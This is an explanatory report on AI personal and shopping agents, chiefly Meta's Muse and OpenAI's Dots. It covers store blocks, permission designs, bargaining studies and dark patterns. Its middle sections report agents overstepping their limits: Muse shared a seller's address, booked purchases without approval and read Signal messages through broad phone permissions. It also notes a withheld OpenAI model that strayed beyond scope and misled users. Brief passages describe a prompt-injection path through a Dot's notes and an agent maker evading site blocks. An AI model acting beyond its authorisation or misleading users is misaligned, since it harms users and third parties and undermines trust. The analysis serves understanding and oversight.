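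By 1 December the judge had cut some of Amazon's amended suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims, but Perplexity's success in August on the design of its desktop browser evidently didn't end the case against its mobile version.

### What stores can still do

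The August ruling limits Amazon's use of hacking law, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. On 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse launched, Amazon blocked the Meta agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and Meta had declined. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse doesn't see the passwords it uses, but Muse can still read a customer's order history. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

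A block works only if the store can recognise the agent. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests. An agent's maker can leave that text out. The store can look for other signs, but the maker can then change the software to remove them, as Amazon says Perplexity did within a day.

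Stores can also rely on contracts. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit noted that its decision didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. But IAPP points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to customers who use or allow an agent, not to companies like Perplexity. The most direct way for a store to enforce such rules would be to act against its own customers. It would probably rather close an account than sue, but the customer could still lose their order history and any money held in the account.

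Suing the agent's maker would avoid this. Ropes & Gray lists possible claims for breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, here the store's servers. To claim breach of contract, the store would have to show that the maker had agreed to its terms. To claim trespass, it might have to show that the agent's visits did some harm, and an agent buying a kettle puts little more strain on a server than the customer would.

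When Amazon blocked Muse, it had not sued Meta. It told reporters the two companies were in direct discussions and declined to comment on possible legal action.

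## Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots: personal agents with access to accounts

Amazon could block Muse from its store, but a personal agent also affects people who have no way to block it. Someone buying a second-hand table may be bargaining with one, and a message to a friend may end up in the memory of the friend's agent. These encounters probably became much more common in the autumn of 2026, when Meta released a free version of Muse and OpenAI followed with Dots.

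### Launch, price and reach

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. It offers a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, The Indian Express reported. By November, Muse had more than 10 million downloads, and about a quarter of the people who had set up accounts were using it each day, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

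OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September for customers who paid much more. Individuals needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 Plus plan and brought it to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, so Dots could catch up with Muse quickly.

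### What the agents can reach

The two products are so similar that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, accidentally called Dots "Muse" in an interview. Each agent has its own cloud computer and browser, so it can keep working after the user puts their phone away. The separate computer also keeps the agent's mistakes away from files on the user's own machine, unless the user connects that machine too. It protects the user's accounts less, because a mistaken email still reaches its recipient when the agent sends it from the cloud.

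Users choose which apps to connect. According to Meta, Muse users can let the agent read their email but not send any. Dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch and more than 10,000 by December, including Gmail, Google Drive and the grocery service Instacart. OpenAI shares these connections between Dots, ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* points out. Someone who connected their email to ChatGPT for one purpose may therefore later give a Dot access to it without deciding to.

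Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from managers such as 1Password. In the United States, Plus subscribers can also let a Dot buy things through ChatGPT's Wallet. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, which covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases.

The agents also remember what they learn. Muse users can tell the agent to forget a particular thing, but Dots users can't delete a single memory without deleting the whole Dot, according to Engadget. They can only ask it not to use some information. Dots users also can't see individual memories. If they disconnect an app, the Dot stops reading it but keeps what it has already saved.

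### When they act and when they ask

Meta runs a second agent, called the Sentinel, on Muse's cloud computer, and it must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. A user can limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that they didn't want to ask about every small action because they feared people would approve requests by reflex. Meta has good reason to worry about this, since Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of its permission prompts.

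OpenAI lets each user write Custom Rules that set which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Some actions, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data, require the user's explicit consent, as Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts.

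| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Work nobody has asked for | Makes suggestions based on what it remembers | Reads connected apps and saves private notes |
| Actions it asks about | Sensitive ones, such as sending an email or buying something | Changing passwords, permanently deleting data and other "important actions" |
| How users set limits | By app, task, transaction or period | By action: do it alone, ask first or never do it |
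| Removing a single memory | The user tells Muse to forget it | Not possible without deleting the Dot |

When a Dot has no assigned work, it looks through connected apps for anything useful, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In this mode it can read and take notes, but its tools don't let it directly send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. Neither the Dot nor the user's Custom Rules can lift this limit, according to Search Engine Journal. Summer Yue's agent deleted her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. An agent without a tool for deleting email couldn't do that, even if it ignored its instructions.

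The limit applies only to work that nobody has assigned. A user who tells a Dot to "keep my inbox under control" has assigned it almost anything it could do with email, so the user's Custom Rules and OpenAI's other checks have to prevent mistakes. Reading can also be dangerous, because a Dot doing research might read a stranger's email containing a prompt injection, copy the planted instruction into its notes and come across it again later, when it has the tools to act on it. OpenAI does apply its usual safety checks to anything a Dot does with its findings.

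Muse also acts without being asked. Meta's examples include turning a recipe the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list and suggesting a menu for the user's dinner party. On its launch page, Meta doesn't describe a read-only mode like OpenAI's. It relies instead on Muse asking before it does anything sensitive.

When OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers in December, it said a Dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but would still check before important actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). This should help with approval fatigue. Someone who has approved the same grocery order every Friday for two months gains little from being asked again, and may pay more attention to other requests if the Dot skips that one.

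It is hard to decide which permissions a user has already given. Approval for one grocery order may not cover the next, which might cost twice as much or come from a different shop. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode's classifier were mistakes of this kind. OpenAI also added a view in which users can see what a Dot is doing and stop it. That may help with an hour-long job but is unlikely to help with an order that takes seconds.

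### A sale on Marketplace

In one sale on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling second-hand goods, Muse acted for the seller. It agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup, all decisions the seller might have wanted to make personally. It then told the waiting buyer that the seller was there.

1. **The price.** Someone who asks an agent to sell something can expect it to bargain, and Meta advertises Muse's ability to negotiate. The seller may still have wanted to set a minimum. If Muse agreed to too little, the seller could back out, though the buyer would have reason to be annoyed.
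2. **The address.** A buyer has to know where to collect an item, so sending an address also serves the sale. But nobody can take an address back. Many people would rather meet a stranger in a public place, and anyone who lives with the seller shares the risk without having been asked.
3. **The pickup.** This commits the seller to being somewhere and the buyer to making a journey. An agent can check a calendar, but calendars contain only the plans that people have written down.
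4. **The message to the waiting buyer.** Muse runs on a computer in a data centre and can't look out of the seller's window. Unless the seller had told it they were there, or it had access to their location, it was guessing.

Permission to sell an item plausibly covers the first step and perhaps the third, but much less clearly the second. The seller can decide who gets their address, so sending it was an overeager action if they hadn't agreed to that. Permission can't settle whether the fourth step was acceptable, because the buyer relies on the message being true and the seller's consent wouldn't make a false message less misleading.

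A user who approves a task hasn't approved each action in it, and a longer task is more likely to include an action they would have refused. Suppose a user would refuse 2% of an agent's actions if they saw each one in advance. If the actions are independent, a task with 20 actions has a 33% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.98^20). The user may be happy to delegate each kind of task and still regularly dislike something the agent does.

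Asking about all 20 actions would bring back the approval fatigue that Meta wants to avoid. It would be better to ask once, before giving a buyer the seller's home address. Muse could report that a buyer has offered $80 and wants to come at six, and ask whether to accept and send the address. The seller could then make a real decision based on the relevant facts.

Neither company's published rules clearly require this. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of sensitive actions. A chat message from a seller is neither, although "sensitive" could cover a home address. A Custom Rule that let a Dot send messages would treat "Yes, it's still available" the same as a message containing an address, unless the rule took account of the content. A separate check on outgoing messages, such as the Sentinel, could distinguish the two, but it would still need information about whether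 this seller minded sharing the address.

### What Meta's employees reported

For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse.

One employee posted that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly signed up his dog for insurance at $888 a month instead of the $200 he had been paying, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Meta says Muse asks before it makes a purchase. If the Airbnb report is accurate, Muse either failed to ask or mistook something the employee had said for approval. Link's protections may not help, since they mainly cover goods that are damaged, lost or returned.

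Some of the most alarming posts contained information that seemed to belong to other people. In November, Muse added the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account to one employee's usual weather and tide information for fishing, though he had never discussed banking with it. Other employees received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. Muse also offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, then acknowledged that it had probably drawn on someone else's conversation.

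Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had shown people real data from other accounts.

A language model can invent a balance of $2,722.58 as easily as a round number, so the exact figures in the messages are weak evidence of a leak. Muse's comment about the coffee table is also weak evidence, since Muse could have made it up. Meta says some of the false reports contained made-up Bitcoin balances, which supports its explanation for those cases but not necessarily for the rest.

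To find out, someone would have to look for a real account with the same balance at the time of the message, and only Meta or the banks could easily do that. The check may become harder because Meta plans to offer a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key to their data, so even Meta can't read it. That would improve privacy, but it would also leave Meta with less to examine when a user suspects a leak.

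If Muse leaked the balances, it exposed the finances of someone who probably doesn't know. If it made them up, a user who did have accounts at those banks might have believed the figures and spent money based on them.

The timing casts some doubt on Meta's assurance that it has fixed the problem. In late September, a member of the Muse team described a similar user report as a temporary glitch, resolved the same day. The message about bank balances came more than a month later. Meta may have fixed the first fault, and a different one may have caused the same symptoms, but users had no way to know that.

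Two dozen posts can't show how common these problems are among millions of users. According to UA.News, Meta told Ars Technica that its employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, so some of the faults may never have reached customers. But customers' complaints may be harder to find, because customers don't have an internal group that a journalist can later search. The problems might be "isolated", but an outsider can't judge that without knowing the number of faults and sessions.

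### How Muse read Signal messages

There is better evidence that Muse can access private messages, because people outside Meta reproduced it. An employee using Muse on her own phone was surprised when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to see notifications on Android phones.

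Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices and got different results:

- On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications, which often contain a message's text.
- On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides to help people with disabilities operate a computer.
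- On an iPhone, the requests were blocked.

In the two successful tests, Muse bypassed the Connector, Meta's tool for linking it to an app, and used permissions from its initial setup. It read the messages on the recipient's phone, which has to decrypt them to display them. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* explains that Muse didn't break Signal's encryption, which protects messages on their way between phones.

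The testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee said that it had brought up her sister's message unprompted. The tests confirm that Muse could read Signal messages without a connection to Signal, but they don't show how often it does so without being asked. They also make it harder to attribute the behavior to a version that only Meta's staff use, since the testers were outsiders and presumably had the public one.

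Roberts replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Google made a similar point about Android notifications. Both statements fit the employee's account if she agreed during setup to let Muse see notifications without realising that they would include her sister's messages. The colleague's remark about a default setting suggests that at least some people never made a conscious choice.

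The disagreement resembles the one over the Marketplace sale. Meta treats permission to see notifications as permission to read everything in them, while the employee thought of Signal as a separate app she had never connected. A person who gives an agent access to notifications may be thinking of calendar reminders and delivery updates. Meta could prevent the misunderstanding by naming, during setup, the messaging apps Muse will be able to read.

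According to Meta, the Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. That is a sensible way to stop an unwanted email or purchase. It is less useful against unwanted reading when Muse gets a message through a permission on the user's own phone and mentions it only to the user.

Before the Reuters investigation, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine had accused Muse of reading private chats from the Messages app on his Mac. Messages can sync with an iPhone, so an agent that can't read texts on the phone may be able to read them on the computer. Someone who wants to keep an agent from reading their messages has to check every device that stores them.

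### People who never installed an agent

Suppose Anna, who doesn't use an agent, writes to her friend Ben on Signal about a medical test. Ben has given Muse permission to see his notifications. Muse can then read Anna's message, mention it to Ben and save information from it. Even if Anna set the message to disappear after a day, the saved information could last much longer.

Ben has most of the controls. He can disconnect apps, tell Muse to forget something, review the record of its actions and opt out of having his interactions used to train Meta's models. Anna can't do any of this, and she may not know that Ben has an agent. If Ben instead used a Dot, and it had read Anna's message through a connected app, he couldn't delete that one memory without deleting the Dot.

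Anna has always depended on Ben's discretion, because he could show her message to his wife or forward it. But he would be deciding to share that particular message, and he would know he had. An agent can read every message as it arrives, without Ben thinking about any of them.

These agents are useful partly because they use information about other people. Meta suggests that Muse could remember the dietary restrictions of its user's friends before it sends dinner invitations. Most friends would be pleased if the host remembered, but what someone won't eat can reveal an illness or a religion.

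Even if few people use these agents, it is difficult to keep messages away from them. If 1% of people give an agent access to their messages, someone who writes to 100 people has about a 63% chance of writing to at least one such user (1 − 0.99^100). This assumes that users are spread evenly, but they probably cluster in some groups of friends. In a group chat, one member's agent is enough to expose everyone's messages.

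Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued against industry-wide safety standards, saying that companies already have reasons to build safe products: they want customers' trust and fear legal trouble. Wanting customers' trust gives Meta only a weak reason to protect Anna, because she isn't a customer. If she dislikes how Muse treats her, she can't stop using it, as Ben can, and could only withdraw her friendship with him.

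Some banks and retailers block agents, and Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios.

### What Apple, regulators and privacy groups have done

Apple has made the most concrete change. In October it said it would give people more control over what apps can read on a Mac, and that some developers had used the Full Disk Access setting in ways that could put users at risk. On 16 November it released a test version of macOS that separates the accessibility tools from broader control of the computer and adds permissions designed for agents.

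The Straits Times reported that this effectively closed the route Muse had used on the Mac. However, Apple said permissions users had already granted would stay in effect, according to IBTimes UK, so the route may be closed only for people who set up an agent afterwards. Anyone who gave Muse those permissions in September would have to find them and turn them off to end that access. The change doesn't affect Android, where Google said it was considering ways to give people more control.

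Separating the permissions should also help people with disabilities. A screen reader needs access to everything on the screen to read it aloud, so Apple couldn't simply remove that access. With a separate permission for agents, a blind user can keep using a screen reader and still deny agents that access.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called Meta's launch of Muse "technologically reckless" and asked for a standard way for developers to mark an app as off limits to agents. AI companies would have to respect the mark, and Apple and Google would enforce it. The mark would do more for Anna than any setting on Ben's phone, because Signal could protect all its users' messages at once.

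Ben might object that they are his messages too. Someone with poor eyesight or 300 unread texts may have a good reason to want an agent's help, and under Whittaker's proposal Signal could refuse it on the user's behalf. A compromise would be to block agents by default but let the user open a single conversation to an agent, ideally with a notice visible to the other person. Ben could still copy a message into an agent by hand, but he would be choosing to share that particular message.

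The Irish Data Protection Commission has acted on the narrower question of what companies may do with other people's data once an agent has collected it. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, the commission got X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop training AI on third parties' data that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. Such data could include holiday photographs that someone sends to a friend whose account is connected to the agent.

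This automatically protects people like Anna from having their messages used to build the next model. It doesn't stop the friend's agent from reading and remembering the photographs to help its user. Dots reached the European Economic Area in December, so European regulators may have to consider the same question about OpenAI.

### Dots' record so far

Journalists have documented far more trouble with Muse than with Dots. The only publicly recorded failures from the launch of Dots were a few small stumbles during live demonstrations on stage. In November Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, wrote that he was "recently seeing a lot more positives" about Dots' unprompted work "after many improvements", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). His comment suggests that early users had been less impressed, but it doesn't suggest that a Dot had harmed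 anyone.

OpenAI had more serious problems with other agents just before the launch. On 25 September it disclosed that some of its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Those agents can't have been customers' Dots, which weren't available until four days later. On 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, an OpenAI safety executive said, it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". Business Standard reported that the model had also shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions.

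A personal agent has to stay within scope, so it is reassuring that OpenAI tested for this and withheld a model that fell short. Dots ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the decision, saying that the newer model was "a little bit worse" on a few tests. But it was still worse than its predecessor at something Dots users would depend on. OpenAI has since changed the models that power Dots.

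Dots's shorter list of failures is poor evidence that it is safer than Muse. Until December, an individual had to pay at least $100 a month for Dots, while anyone in the United States could download Muse for free, so Muse probably had many more users to report problems. Reuters also obtained Meta's internal posts, and OpenAI's staff may have written similar ones that no journalist has seen.

The tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute didn't compare Muse with Dots either. A Dot can connect to a user's PC and control it, so it might read messages on the screen much as Muse did. The read-only limit on proactive research wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, because the employee with the Signal message was upset about what Muse had read, and Muse hadn't sent anything to anyone else. OpenAI's requirement that the research use only permitted sources matters more here, as long as users understand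 what they have permitted.

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can choose an "Always ask" setting that requires ChatGPT to get approval even to read from connected apps. This would give Ben a chance to think before an agent opened his messages. It would also interrupt him constantly if he wanted the agent to watch his inbox, so the people who would gain most from a Dot are the least likely to choose this setting.

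OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that a user can forward a conversation to the agent or copy it in. It also wants Dots to be able to join meetings. Both features would expose more people's words to an agent they hadn't chosen. But if a Dot is listed among an email's recipients, the other people on the thread can at least see it and decide what to write.

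## Agents that buy, sell and bargain for people

When Muse sold an item on Facebook Marketplace, it agreed on the price as well as the pickup. A seller in that position can't tell whether a better agent would have got a higher price. Buyers have the same problem, so an agent can cost its user money even when it stays within its permissions and makes no obvious mistake.

### Project Deal

Most research on bargaining agents uses invented goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in real goods that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging service, without consulting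 the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees brought in the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, and exchanged them.

Anthropic ran the market four times at once, with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and participants didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four. This design let Anthropic compare the prices the same item sold for when different models handled the sale.

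| What Anthropic compared | Result with Opus rather than Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About two more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, which could be chance |

The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its user about 12–13% on a typical deal. Some gaps were much larger. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after letting several buyers bid against each other, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another.

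The ruby example shows how much can depend on the opening price. In a simulated market in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer also influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side, even though they could have opened at any price. Agents based on a Gemini model gave up some profit to complete a trade, while agents based on a GPT model mostly held out for better prices.

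Telling a weak model to bargain hard didn't clearly make up for its weakness. People who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for those prices, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

These price gaps come only from completed deals, so they may partly reflect Opus finding more eager buyers rather than bargaining better. The seller gets the extra money either way. A bigger limitation is that the traders were colleagues, some of whom had asked their agents to be nice, while a business would have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

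Part of Opus's gain came at other people's expense, since the buyer pays the extra $2.68 that the seller receives. If everyone had the same model, much of this advantage would cancel out. If companies reserve their best models for their most expensive plans, people who can't afford those plans may also pay more for other things.

### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

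The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them (61%) preferred their results from the Opus run. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 78%, so most people may have been able to tell the difference, or nobody may have. Participants were also ranking whole collections of purchases and sales, and someone might reasonably prefer the one with the item they wanted most, even at a worse price.

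The fairness ratings are more convincing and easy to understand, since most people would call $17 and $20 equally fair for a used lamp. The participants could also see the results of all four runs, which ordinary users can't. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65.

Other failures are much easier to notice. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

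### Taking the first offer

An agent that buys from businesses also has to decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a market simulated by Microsoft, where agents represented both the customers and the businesses. The customers wanted food from a Mexican restaurant or work from a contractor, with requirements such as outdoor seating. Each customer's agent had instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price. It searched a directory, wrote to businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

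When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model accepted the first proposal it received 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if all the offers are equal, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't compare them. If many customers used such agents, a business could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices.

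The order of search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, the leading models chose each about equally often. But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

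All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) tested some newer models on a simpler task, choosing between hotels. The hotels were based on 179 real properties in New York. Five small models, out of 28 models tested, took whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time. Most of the others weighed price against quality, but in very different ways. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393.

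The higher figure isn't necessarily a worse deal, since the more expensive rooms tended to have better reviews. But if a user just asks for a hotel, the choice depends on how the model weighs price against reviews, and a cheaper version of the same model may weigh them differently. At a typical price, GPT-5.4 treated one extra point of review score as worth $107 a night, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, treated it as worth $500. Kireyev showed the models all their options at once, so the results don't show whether newer models would wait for a second proposal.

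### Websites designed to mislead

Many shops use dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for a warranty. These designs were made to influence people, unlike text planted to hijack an agent. People might expect an agent to resist them better than a person would, since it doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that agents avoided dark patterns about as well as people did. The researchers used a browser extension to add dark patterns to 55 real websites, then set 313 tasks such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

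| Design | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake claims of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 66–100% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden cost or other information | 18% | 8–15% |

Agents and people both resisted obvious pressure well but did badly with details that are easy to miss. Every agent did worse than people on preselected options, although the differences for individual designs could be due to chance. The participants were mostly young, well-educated people who shopped online every week, so an agent might still do better than someone less used to these tricks.

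Agents did much worse in *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), where dark patterns steered them in 55–79% of attempts, compared with 31–33% for people. GPT-5 was steered by about 70% of the designs in this study but only 32% in SusBench. The studies used different websites and different software around the model, and either difference could explain the gap. Fake signs of popularity steered agents in at least 60% of attempts in DECEPTICON, though agents in SusBench almost always ignored them. An agent's overall failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular shop's website.

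Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published repeat of either with newer ones.

Agents may do better when catching extra charges is part of the job. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The contract included an add-on that renters paid for unless they cancelled it online. Renters without help cancelled it in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% for renters with an assistant that could act for them.

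These assistants saved their users an average of $13.70 a day, or $8.70 after the companies had adjusted their prices and fees. People without assistants didn't pay detectably more. About $3.70 of the $8.70 came from avoiding days when a renter failed to book a car and had to take taxis. Simulated renters without assistants had this problem on about one day in six, which seems far too often for real travellers, so the estimated total saving is probably too high.

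### A loss of 3%

Suppose someone's agent makes five purchases a week at about $40 each, and each costs 3% more than it needed to. The user loses about $1.20 per purchase, which is hard to notice on a receipt but adds up to about $312 over a year's 260 purchases.

A seller could plausibly charge an extra 3% without offering a better product. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models pairs of matched products, such as headphones, and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. For the models most sensitive to price, being listed first offset a price increase of up to 3.2%. A sentence calling the product a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset an increase of 12.9% with GPT-4o, or about $17 on a $130 item, but only 1.8% with a Claude Sonnet model. Most of these models are now old, and the percentages measure how much extra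 a seller could try to charge, not what users lose on average.

The user in the example could discover the loss from a year of records. Suppose the user's estimates of a fair price are typically wrong by $6 in either direction. An overcharge of $1.20 is then impossible to see in any one sale. But if the errors are independent, the average over 260 purchases is typically wrong by only about $0.37 (6 ÷ √260), so an average overcharge of $1.20 would stand out. The user would have to look up a fair price for all 260 purchases, however, which is most of the work they used the agent to avoid.

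### Who else the agent earns money for

So far the losses have come from models that bargain badly or are easily swayed. The company behind an agent may also profit when its users get a worse deal, for example if it earns commissions, sells advertising or owns a store.

*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of shopping sites that charge sellers a share of the price, and so earn more when people buy more expensive versions of a product. If an agent's maker earned a 10% commission, it would get $5 from a $50 kettle and $7 from a $70 one. Steering the user to the more expensive kettle would earn the maker an extra $2 and cost the user an extra $20.

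Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that the better a model understands what a user wants, the better it can match adverts to that user, so advertising becomes more valuable as the assistant improves.

Amazon has several of these interests. Its Buy for Me agent can shop at other stores, and in May 2026 Amazon combined it with other features in Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products based on a customer's history. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its advertising relationships affect the results. The brief shows that Amazon has a reason to steer its customers, but doesn't establish that it does so.

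Users can protect themselves to some extent. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models and to zero in every OpenAI model tested. But people have to know to ask, and someone whose agent reorders groceries automatically may never see a recommendation to question.

### Stanford's proposal

Lawyers and doctors have a duty to put their clients' and patients' interests before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a similar duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy agents. It would apply to the companies because software can't be sued and has no money to pay damages. They think existing US law probably doesn't impose this duty, so Congress or a regulator would have to create it. It would include at least four obligations:

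- Companies would disclose commissions and other business relationships that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

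They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because users often can't see which options the agent rejected or why. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would also prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense, but its future is uncertain.

The duty against steering would be hard to enforce, because a single bad purchase is weak evidence of steering. Suppose an AI travel agent owned by a hotel group books one of the group's rooms for $100 more than a similar room nearby. The agent may have put more weight on the reviews. Even between models with no commission to earn, average prices in Kireyev's test differed by $146.

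A platform may steer an agent's purchases without leaving any incriminating instruction to find. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform could list the highest-bidding sellers first and profit from an agent's tendency to choose early options, without knowing about that tendency. A law that required proof of intent would not cover this kind of steering, even though it costs the user as much as deliberate steering.

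Repeated tests would provide better evidence. An investigator could ask the agent to choose between the same two hotels hundreds of times and change only which one pays a commission. If the bookings followed the commission, neither price nor quality could explain the pattern. Outsiders usually can't change who pays a commission, though, so a regulator would probably need access to the company's systems.

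Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because users can't see the steering and each would usually lose only a little. They also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That would help when a customer complains about a costly hotel booking, but a $1.20 loss that nobody noticed would go unreported.

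It is also unclear how large a loss must be to count as material. A court might reasonably ignore a loss of $1.20, but if a million people each lost $312 a year, the total would be $312 million. The duty would protect everyday shoppers very little unless the law treated an agent's purchases together. Even then, shoppers might have to wait, because the proposal would start with sectors such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist.

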